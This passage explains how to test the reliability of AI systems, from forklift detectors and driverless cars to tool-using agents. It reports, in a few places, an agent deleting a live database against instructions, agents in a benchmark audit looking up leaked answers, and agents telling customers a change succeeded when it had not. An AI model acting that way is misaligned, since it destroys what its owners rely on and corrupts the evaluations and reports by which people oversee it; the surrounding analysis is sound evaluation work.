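Independence is probably the easiest condition to violate without noticing. Video easily produces thousands of frames, but successive frames of one person are nearly the same picture. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0, every frame counts as a separate test, and if ρ is 1, all of a person's frames together count as one test.

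Suppose the team films 30 workers for ten seconds each and gets 3,000 frames, and the detector finds the worker in all of them. If the correlation between frames of the same worker is 0.9, the frames are worth about 33 independent trials. They support a claim that the miss rate is below about 1 in 12, not 1 in 1,000. The team can't estimate the correlation from a test without misses, so it has to take a figure from elsewhere or, more cautiously, count each worker as one trial. Even separate encounters may not be independent if they all involve the same 20 employees.

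A simulator can run 300,000 encounters in a few days, but the results support the claim only as far as the simulator matches the real warehouse.

### The limits for very rare failures

For some systems, even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is far too high. Civil aviation usually aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, testing that claim takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft and 342 years for a thousand.

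In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded from this kind of calculation that statistical testing cannot establish such rates. They also examined two possible ways to avoid so much testing. One is the reliability growth model, in which engineers record the times between failures as programmers fix the faults, then fit a curve to those times and extrapolate. For the curve to come near one failure in a billion hours, the last recorded intervals would have to be enormously long, so these models still require excessive testing.

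The other way to reduce the testing needed is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and decide the output by vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run once in 100 million. But the versions may well fail on the same hard inputs, and Butler and Finelli found that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. To check independence, engineers would have to look for joint failures, which takes about as many runs as testing the combined system directly.

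Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two reliability researchers in London, made a related argument in Bayesian terms the same year. In Bayesian statistics, a person starts with a prior, which spreads their belief over the possible failure rates, and updates it on the evidence. Suppose someone knows nothing about how good the detector is and treats every miss rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* encounters without a miss, the chance of another *n* without a miss is (*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1), or about one half. After 2,995 encounters without a miss, this person therefore has only about even odds that the next 2,995 will also be free of misses. Confidence in a very long failure-free future requires either a very long failure-free past or strong beliefs from some other source. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically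 justified "relatively modest".

These arguments apply to software in general, and their mathematics is hard to fault. They still leave many reliability claims about the forklift testable. Testing can readily support a claim of 1 in 1,000, and even 1 in 100,000 is feasible for a supplier with a large fleet and a stable product.

### Adding prior evidence

Before the test, engineers already know how the team built the detector, how earlier versions performed and what component tests found. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge, but the answer may then depend heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can really justify. Few people could say, for example, whether a miss rate of 1 in 4,000 is more likely than one of 1 in 5,000.

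Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood helped to develop, needs only one statement from the assessor, such as being 80% sure that the detector misses no more than 1 person in 10,000. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. If the detector must miss no more than 1 person in 1,000, that prior puts 80% of the belief at 1 in 10,000, the worst rate the statement allows, and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where testing is least likely to expose a detector that fails the requirement.

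The odds that the detector is acceptable start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Each encounter without a miss multiplies them by 0.9999 / 0.999, and they have to reach 19 to 1 for the assessor to be 95% sure:

> 4 × (0.9999 / 0.999)^*n* ≥ 19

This takes 1,731 encounters instead of 2,995. If the assessor is 90% sure at the start, 830 are enough. An assessor who is only 50% sure needs 3,270, which is more than the ordinary test requires, so weak prior evidence gains nothing here. (The two kinds of result aren't quite equivalent, as only the Bayesian one is a probability that this detector is good enough.)

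The method also doesn't make very low rates practical to test. Suppose the requirement is 1 in 100,000 and the assessor is 80% sure that the true rate is no more than 1 in a million. The test would still require about 173,000 encounters, which would take one forklift 20 years. It's also unclear how anyone could become 80% sure of that.

That is the main objection, and it is stronger for learned components than for ordinary software. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes the necessary prior knowledge as quite hard to gather for a model that accepts an immense range of inputs and can fail after small changes to them. Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed a Bayesian method for self-driving cars that combined road data with knowledge about components, but they did not discuss where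 that knowledge would come from. The 2021 model is partly an attempt to supply it.

### Weighting robustness by the operational profile

Dong and colleagues estimate the chance that a classifier mislabels a random input from real use. They test the model on many small variations of each known example, and then give most weight to the examples that resemble common inputs. The procedure has four steps:

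1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells. In real image collections, pictures with different correct labels usually differ by at least some minimum distance. If a cell is smaller than this distance, every picture in it should have the same correct label, so one labelled photograph can serve as the oracle for the whole cell.
2. Estimate how likely the next input is to fall in each cell, by smoothing over a sample of data from actual use.
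3. Generate random variations within each cell and count the share that the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply the share of errors in each cell by the cell's probability, add up the results, and carry the uncertainty of the estimates through to an upper bound.

The overall error rate is λ = Σ Op*ᵢ* λ*ᵢ*, where Op*ᵢ* is the probability of cell *i* and λ*ᵢ* is the model's error rate within it. The forklift's weighted average has the same form, with two very large cells, one for good light and one for low light.

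The researchers first tried this on artificial data, in which each input is a point in a square and the model assigns it to one of two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells for two of the three datasets and 250,000 cells for the densest.

| Dataset | Error on an ordinary test set | Average error, all cells equal | Error weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
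| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting raises the estimate by nearly two thirds because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the model makes most of its mistakes. The researchers wanted to capture this effect.

The gap between the first and last columns is more worrying. If the test points follow the operational profile, the ordinary test error estimates the same quantity, yet in the main example it is almost four times as high. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to how robust these particular models are. Another likely cause is the treatment of cells that contain no data. The correct label for these cells is unknown, so the procedure takes a vote among the model's own predictions. A model that is wrong throughout such a cell is therefore counted as correct there.

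The published upper bounds also look too tight. For the main example, the estimate is 0.4891% and the bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%. The paper's formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give about 0.88% with the listed variance. The published figure matches adding 1.96 times the listed variance without taking the square root. The bound may still be right if the variance column actually holds standard deviations, but this needs checking before anyone relies on it.

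Photographs have too many possible cells to test them all, so the researchers compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space and test a random sample of cells. They applied this to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, improved the model's estimated reliability. On a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, the same training cut the model's average precision on normal images from 0.98 to about 0.81. The results suggested that the training could make the model less reliable overall, which a test of robustness alone could have missed.

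These case studies mostly compare one training method or weighting with another. They suggest that the estimate changes in reasonable ways when the method or weighting changes, which is a weaker finding than showing that it matches the failures counted in service.

The method rests on seven assumptions, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some are doubtful. One is that the available data follow the operational profile, but developers usually collect balanced training data so that the model also learns rare cases. For the forklift, that could mean equal numbers of bright and dim photographs when only 5% of encounters are dim. Another assumption is that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, but real lighting doesn't vary evenly. The method also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, largely because the mathematics would otherwise be intractable.

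The approach would help the forklift team less than the formula suggests. The variations around a daylight photograph of a worker do not include the same worker in a dark aisle, so the team still needs photographs taken there. The model also covers only whether a label is correct, so the team would need a separate measure of whether the detector registers the person in time. Still, the researchers doubt that any equally rigorous method could rely on weaker assumptions, and the approach gets more information from each labelled photograph than a plain accuracy score does.

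### Evidence from driverless miles

Self-driving cars have had by far the largest public test of this kind. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Using the failure-free formula with miles in place of encounters, we find that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

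Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than setting an upper bound on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. (The forklift team would need about 96,000 encounters to measure a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 that closely.) Cars with a death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive 11 billion miles for researchers to have an 80% chance of showing that their rate is lower.

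Kalra and Paddock of RAND assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which was larger than any fleet they knew of. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now reports more than 4 million miles a week with nobody at the wheel, over nine times as many as the assumed fleet would drive.

| Claim | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
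| Death rate no higher than human drivers', if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
| Death rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| Death rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 500 years | over 50 years |
| Injury rate 20% below human drivers' | 161 million | 7.3 years | 9 months |

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so it presumably passed 275 million in July. That distance alone isn't evidence about deaths, because the formula also requires that nobody died. Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. RAND's figure is also an average for all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

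The results for injuries are much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same places, a reduction of 82%. It had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, based on about three crashes where the human rate would predict 58. With so few crashes, and allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. In an earlier peer-reviewed paper based on 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. In the same paper, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

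The comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark, which has its own operational profile. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore weights the human rates by where its cars drive, much as the forklift team weights its miss rates by light. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. The conclusion doesn't depend on this correction, since the reduction would still be about 74% without it.

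Most of this analysis comes from Waymo, though the company publishes its crash list and mileage for others to check. Insurance claims are a partly separate source of evidence. A study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent-model cars. Waymo lists the study as still under peer review.

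Together, the data make it hard to doubt that these cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers would have on the same streets. RAND's pessimistic conclusions were about deaths and small improvements, and they still largely hold for both. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet with half the human death rate could demonstrate the difference in roughly 1.1 billion miles, though the formula's approximation is poor with only about six deaths.

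The mileage total also combines many versions of the software, which breaks the condition that the system stay the same. Waymo points out that safety researchers commonly pool versions and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. It uses a separate review to approve each new release. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it gives less evidence about the version on the road today. Suppose a release stays in use for three months and covers 52 million miles. At current rates, it would have about 35 injury crashes, clearly fewer than the nearly 200 that human drivers would have. At the average American death rate, there would be 0.57 deaths over the same distance, so a release that killed nobody could easily be no better than a human driver at avoiding deaths.

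## Testing agents by repeated runs and injected faults

Testers score the forklift's detector by counting the people it finds and misses. With an agent, they count whole tasks, each of which takes a series of tool calls. An agent that succeeds at a task today may fail at it tomorrow. Suppose the warehouse also uses an agent to manage deliveries. When a customer asks to move Thursday's delivery to Friday, the agent looks up the booking, checks for a free loading bay, changes the record and replies. It might change the wrong booking, or tell the customer the delivery has moved when it hasn't.

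### Why one run per task misleads

Agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from a single run of each task, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the warehouse is choosing between two agents. Agent A always fails the same tenth of tasks, perhaps every request to split a delivery between two days, and always succeeds at the rest. Agent B can do every task but fails one time in ten, at random. With one run per task, both score about 90%.

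The team can see the difference by running each task eight times. Agent A succeeds every time on 90% of the tasks and fails every time on the rest, so its chance of eight successes in a row, averaged across tasks, is 90%. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on each run of every task, so its chance of eight in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

| | Agent A (always fails the same tenth) | Agent B (fails at random) |
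|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| All eight runs succeed | 90% | 43% |
| At least one of eight runs succeeds | 90% | almost 100% |

Researchers call the chance that all *k* runs succeed pass^*k*, and the chance that at least one does pass@*k*. A team can't find pass^8 by raising the average success rate to the eighth power, because that gives 43% for both agents. It has to work task by task. If an agent succeeds at a task in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for *k* successes in a row is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure:

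> C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate for two successes in a row is 60%. The team then averages these estimates over all tasks. To estimate eight successes in a row this way, it needs at least eight runs of each task.

Which agent is better depends on the task. Once the warehouse knows that agent A can't split deliveries, it can send those requests to a person and leave the rest to the agent. Agent B could fail on any request, so a person would have to check all its work. That is practical when checking is easy and a failed attempt does no harm, as with a draft email, because agent B can retry and will nearly always succeed by the second or third try. Retrying doesn't help if the first attempt has already cancelled someone's delivery.

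An agent's runs can differ even when its developers turn off deliberate randomness. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks each next word, to zero wherever the model allowed. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding. A computer can get slightly different results when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and the order may depend on how busy the server is. One different word early in a task can lead to a different tool call. Developers often choose a higher temperature, so tests at zero may overstate how consistent an agent will be in use.

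By the formula for failure-free tests, five successes in five runs of a task support only a claim that the agent fails it less than 45% of the time, at 95% confidence. More runs also don't replace more tasks. Agent A gets the same result every time it repeats a task, so the team learns no more from running each of 26 tasks five times than from running each once. If the agent succeeded at all 26, the team could claim a failure rate below about 11% for similar tasks, compared with 2.3% if it succeeded at 130 different tasks.

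### The Princeton framework

The standard definition of reliability requires a clear notion of failure, an operational profile and stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University think all three are ill-defined for agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may encounter web pages and requests that nobody listed, and the software and data around it keep changing. They therefore propose twelve measures that testers can compute now, as a step towards a formal definition. Their objection applies mainly to general assistants. The delivery agent has only a few tools, and the warehouse has past requests to sample from, so the agent's owner could still write a purpose statement with a failure rate, like the one for the forklift.

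The twelve measures fall under four dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | What testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when someone repeats the task? | Success or failure, the mix and order of actions, and the use of time and money |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Accuracy with faulty tools, altered data formats and reworded requests |
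| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination and a combined score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious are the violations? | The share of tasks without violations, and the severity of the others |

For outcome consistency, testers take the share of a task's runs that succeed, *p*, and calculate

> (2*p* − 1)²

then average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if all its runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. In a very long test, agent A would score 1 and agent B 0.64. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, because the researchers want to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

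Two measures compare the agent's actions between runs. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's. If the delivery agent sometimes checks the loading bay before it changes a booking and sometimes afterwards, the mix of actions is the same but the order isn't. A third measure covers resources such as cost and time. It falls as they vary more between runs, and a score of 0.78 means that they typically vary by about a quarter of their average. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources.

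Each robustness measure is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when customers reword their requests scores 0.9.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100% after it finishes a task. It is well calibrated if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks for which it gives 80%. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures, which testers measure with an AUC, as for the sepsis model. The combined measure, known as the Brier score, is

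> 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It depends more on accuracy than the researchers' aim of separating the two would suggest. An agent with 90% accuracy that gives 90% for every task scores 0.91, although its ratings are useless for finding the failures. An agent that does the same at 50% accuracy scores 0.75.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out because an average could hide rare but serious harm. In 2025, for example, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. For the separate safety score, the researchers multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium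 one and 1 for a severe one. Because this score still uses an average, an agent that deletes a database in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one with minor violations in 4% of tasks. An owner therefore also needs to see the severe violations separately.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs of each task. They added runs with reworded requests, altered data formats and faulty tools. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions they used from GAIA require web searches, files or calculations. In τ-bench, a customer service agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database, which makes it fairly similar to the delivery agent.

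### Results and the corrected consistency measure

The latest results are in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and the overall reliability score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The most reliable agent has an accuracy of 74.6%, and the most accurate one ranks third for reliability. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

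The researchers conclude that gains in reliability lag behind gains in accuracy. That is probably true of some measures, but the overall scores are hard to compare because they use different scales. An agent can improve from useless to good without any gain in outcome consistency. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard scores 0.80 on that measure, higher than ten of the other 14. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and 12 of the 15 agents score above 0.9 for it, which leaves little room for improvement.

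The separate measures are more useful to someone choosing an agent. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination hasn't improved on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard has an AUC of 0.54, barely better than chance, so a warehouse couldn't use its confidence ratings to decide which bookings a person should check. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

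Reworded requests also cause failures. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task the way people type, with typos, fragments and abbreviations such as "pls". The agents lost between 4% and 24% of their normal accuracy. A team testing the delivery agent should therefore use customers' actual messages, not tidy versions written by staff.

The tracker's current figures include a correction to outcome consistency. The original formula, given in Princeton University's *Methodology*, divided the variation among a task's runs by the maximum possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. But it calculated the variation by dividing by one less than the number of runs, a method meant for estimating variation in a wider population. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 whenever the runs disagreed at all, so the score was negative and the software replaced it with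 0. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored 0, the same as a task with three.

Four readers independently reported the mistake. Under the corrected formula, an agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. A smaller bias remains, because a few runs can agree by luck. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs its score will average 0.2.

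Other limits are harder to fix with a formula. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so each task counts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy. The researchers ran each benchmark with a single scaffold (the software that passes messages between the model and its tools), and a different one could change the results. A language model judged the safety violations. The tracker does not include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and later models.

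### Faulty graders and leaked answers

In an agent benchmark, the test oracle is often a program that compares the agent's result with a stored answer. The original airline part of τ-bench had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the remaining 26. Without the faulty tasks, every agent's accuracy rose, and most agents became better calibrated. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the stored answer is wrong.

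When Princeton University researchers audited their own scaffold, they found three ways it helped agents find the answers to the GAIA benchmark. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, the paths of attached files revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases, an agent went straight to one of those copies. An agent that looks up answers will seem accurate and consistent, but neither result would carry over to real work. The researchers have removed the answers and the name from the files and blocked common websites that host GAIA, but other sites may still have copies.

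A grader can also fail because of when it runs. τ-bench judges an agent's success by comparing the agent's final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. To build the correct version, its scoring function resets the database and carries out those actions, but never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own software reads the score only once, so it gets the right result. In Chen (2026), *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, a separate program scored each session after it had ended, when the database already held the correct solution regardless of what the agent had done.

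Chen replayed the recorded tool calls of all 4,320 sessions on a clean database. The number of sessions with a correct final database fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's success rate dropped by between 24 and 34 percentage points. The top-ranked agent also changed, so anyone choosing by the original scores would have picked the wrong one.

Chen's remedy is to test the grader on cases with a known answer. For the delivery agent, the team could run these checks before it trusts any score:

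- An agent that does nothing must fail.
- An agent that tells the customer the delivery has moved, but leaves the booking unchanged, must fail.
- The correct sequence of actions must pass.
- Scoring the same session twice must give the same result and leave the bookings as they were.

Chen put defects into graders to test whether a set of eight checks would catch them. The checks caught 54 of the 57 defective graders that they could in principle have distinguished from a correct one. Chen couldn't apply the method to a second, independently built benchmark, so its general usefulness is uncertain.

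### Injecting faults into tools

An agent that works well when its tools are working normally may fail when one of them, such as a booking system, is slow or returns an error. Testers can measure this by placing a program between the agent and its tools to delay, block or alter some of the tools' replies, much as engineers freeze the image from a forklift's camera in a simulator.

Most agents in the Princeton tests seemed to cope well with faulty tools, and eight of the 15 have a perfect score, but the test was so mild that these perfect scores are weak evidence about how an agent copes when a tool stays broken. The injector starts a fault in 20% of tool calls, then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so a fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of its calls. In a task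 with ten calls, no fault would reach the agent in about four runs out of five.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used much harsher faults. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To find out which faults occur, the researchers collected 57,240 discussions of problems and changes from 1,774 public MCP software projects. A language model sorted them by fault type and duration, and people checked a sample of 117. Among the usable failure reports, 91% described permanent faults, which recur on every call until someone repairs the tool. Explicit error messages made up 71% of faults, and wrong or malformed results without an error message made up 19%.

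The researchers' program, MCP-Injector, then produced faults in these proportions. They tested two open models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on 25 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times in each of three agent frameworks under each of three conditions: without the injector, with the injector inactive, and with faults. This made 1,350 runs in total. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 10.

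Injecting faults lowered the average score for completing the task from 8.08 to 3.23. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score still fell by 57%. An owner who monitors only whether the delivery agent finishes its tasks would miss most of this damage.

Some of the decline was unavoidable. If the only source of data is permanently broken, even an ideal agent can't complete the task and should report the problem. Scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about computer games, but by 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do without a tool. In one unit conversion run, an agent worked out every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, but 1.2 for its use of tools. The average drop of 60% understates the effect of the faults, though, because 12% of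 the runs meant to contain faults never had one. Excluding those runs, the drop is 67%.

The larger model did no better under faults than the smaller one. It kept about the same share of its fault-free score and finished 91.1% of its runs with faults, against 95.6% for the smaller model. But the paper's subtitle, "scale does not purchase fault tolerance", is too strong for this evidence. The agents kept about 40% of their score on average, and the 95% interval for the difference between the models runs from 39 points lower to 37 points higher. Both models also come from the same family. Nearly all the faults were permanent (only 9 of 1,905 were temporary or intermittent), so the test gave little chance to observe skills a larger model might have, such as retrying at the right moment.

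The choice of framework may matter more. Scores fell less with LangChain than with the other two frameworks, but the difference was barely significant for one and not significant for the other. One of those two also made more tool calls and so encountered far more faults, an average of 8.6 per run compared with 2.3 for LangChain.

The mix of faults comes from problems that people reported. People probably won't report a tool that fails for two seconds and recovers, so Iannillo and colleagues call their mix a stress profile. The warehouse team can't use the results to estimate how often its agent will fail. It needs its own tool logs for that, just as the forklift team needs the real share of encounters in low light.

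### What an agent could have known

An agent that passes on false information in a fault test may have ignored evidence to the contrary, or it may have had none. People often assume the former. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes tests designed to distinguish the two.

In one test, the agent asks a tool to change a flight, and the tool reports success although the reservation is unchanged. An agent that looks up the reservation again will see the contradiction. It might do so before telling the customer that the flight has changed in one run, and only afterwards in another. The agent makes the same false statement in both runs, but only in the first does it disregard evidence it already had.

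He et al. ran five agent configurations through 1,191 sessions based on τ-bench, all with injected faults. In 44 sessions, an agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of these, so counting all 44 as cases of ignored evidence would exaggerate that problem by a factor of more than two.

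Developers need this distinction to choose a repair. If the delivery agent never checks whether a booking has changed, they can add a compulsory look-up after every change. If it reads the unchanged booking and still tells the customer that the delivery has moved, another look-up won't help, and they may need a different model or a separate program that compares the reply with the record. Both kinds of session count as failures of the whole system because the customer has the wrong date either way. Testers should record whether the agent made the error and when the contrary evidence appeared.

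### Interrupted actions

Sometimes a tool does its job but the reply gets lost. For example, the delivery agent requests a lorry, but the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation. It may then book two lorries if it tries again, or end up with none if it assumes success when the request never arrived.

A common protection is to make the action idempotent, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. The booking system could give each request its own number and ignore a number it has already processed. A fault-injection experiment in Xu (2026), *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, shows why this isn't enough. Xu replayed 96 stored model responses through several versions of the software that runs an agent, and interrupted it at chosen points. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, three simple versions each repeated an action 117 times. The full version kept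 a permanent record of actions and checked the target system after a crash, and it never repeated an action.

Xu then switched off only the check that runs after a crash. The software still never repeated an action, but in all 100 tests where the crash came after the action, it couldn't establish whether the action had happened. The warehouse wouldn't send a second lorry, but it also couldn't tell the customer whether the first one was coming.

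The protection slowed the system down, and the full version processed about one seventh as many actions as the simplest one. It also didn't mark an action as complete without stored evidence, so when Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 tests ended without a resolution. The study is a single-author preprint that used a simulated target system and one machine at a time, so the exact rates won't carry over to a real warehouse. But the team can easily copy the test by cutting the connection just after a booking and counting the lorries, whatever limits it sets on what the agent may do without approval.

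### Success rates and the length of tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises this effect with a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

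The simplest model of the relation assumes a constant failure rate, like the forklift's fixed chance of a miss at each encounter. If an agent fails at a rate λ per minute of task length, its chance of completing a task of *t* minutes is e^(−λ*t*). The 50% horizon is then ln(2) / λ and the 80% horizon is ln(1.25) / λ. The rate cancels out when one is divided by the other:

> ln(1.25) / ln(2) = 0.32

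An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should therefore have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes, a ratio of about 0.32. Measured ratios are lower. In the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, METR reported a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25.

One likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for the agent. Suppose half the tasks have nine times the failure rate of the other half. The agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short, which lowers the 80% horizon, while the easy ones keep its average success rate up on longer tasks. The ratio then falls from 0.32 to 0.25.

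A fixed weakness like agent A's has a similar effect. If an agent fails a tenth of tasks at any length and has a constant failure rate on the rest, the ratio is

> ln(0.9 / 0.8) / ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.20

The measurement method may also lower the ratio. METR fits one smooth curve to successes and failures across task lengths and reads both horizons from it. Errors in the estimates of how long people take would blur the relation between task length and success, which would flatten the curve and lower the ratio. A low ratio alone is therefore not enough to tell which explanation is correct. The team would have to run the same tasks repeatedly to see whether failures occur at random or always on the same tasks.

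The choice of failure model matters most for an owner who needs high reliability. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would reach 99% on tasks that take a person 52 seconds. If the agent instead fails a tenth of tasks regardless of length, giving it shorter tasks won't get it to 99% until someone finds out which ones it fails.

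## Controlling changes to the model and to its use

A test result applies only to the system tested, in the conditions and for the purpose of the test. All of these can change. A supplier retrains the forklift's detector, a technician fits a new camera, the warehouse replaces its lamps, or a manager adds a night shift. Few teams can repeat every test after every change, so they have to work out which results no longer apply.

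### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Evidence that still holds | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier retrains the detector | Tests of the brakes, and the labelled test photographs | Misses, false alarms and delay in every condition, then stopping tests of the whole forklift |
| A supporting component | A new camera | Tests of the brakes, and most of the hazard analysis | Tests of the detector on images from the new camera, of delay and of camera faults |
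| The surroundings | New lamps or shelving | Results for conditions that still occur | Trials in any new condition, and a check of the threshold |
| The use | A higher speed, or work in the yard | Miss rates for conditions that the old and new uses share | The purpose statement and hazard analysis, then every test they now require |

Retraining usually invalidates more of the evidence about the detector than any other change. Even if the supplier only adds photographs of people in dim aisles, training can adjust all of the detector's internal numbers, so its behaviour in daylight may change too.

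A new camera leaves those numbers alone but changes every image the detector receives, so good results on the old camera's photographs are only weak evidence of how the detector will perform with the new one. Agents have many more supporting components. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the model, prompts, document search, guardrails, coordinating software and user interface as parts of a generative AI medical device that can change. Someone can edit the delivery agent's written instructions in a minute and alter how it handles every request.

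A change in the surroundings may not require new trials. If only the share of low-light encounters changes, the team can recalculate the overall miss rate from the rates it already has for each light level. But if the warehouse lays a glossy floor that nobody has tested, the team needs new trials. Conditions can also drift without anyone deciding to change them, and the team needs monitoring to detect that.

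A change in use can make a system fail even when all its components still work. Suppose a manager raises the forklift's top speed from 2 to 3 metres per second, and the forklift starts to brake half a second after a person appears. Even if the detector never misses anyone, the forklift will hit a person who steps out 4 metres ahead, because it travels 1.5 metres before braking and another 3 metres while braking.

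### From baseline to rollback

Before anyone changes the system, the team records a baseline so that it can later tell whether a fault is new. The baseline includes the versions of the model and camera, the threshold, the purpose statement and the test results for each condition. For the delivery agent, the baseline also includes the written instructions and the tools.

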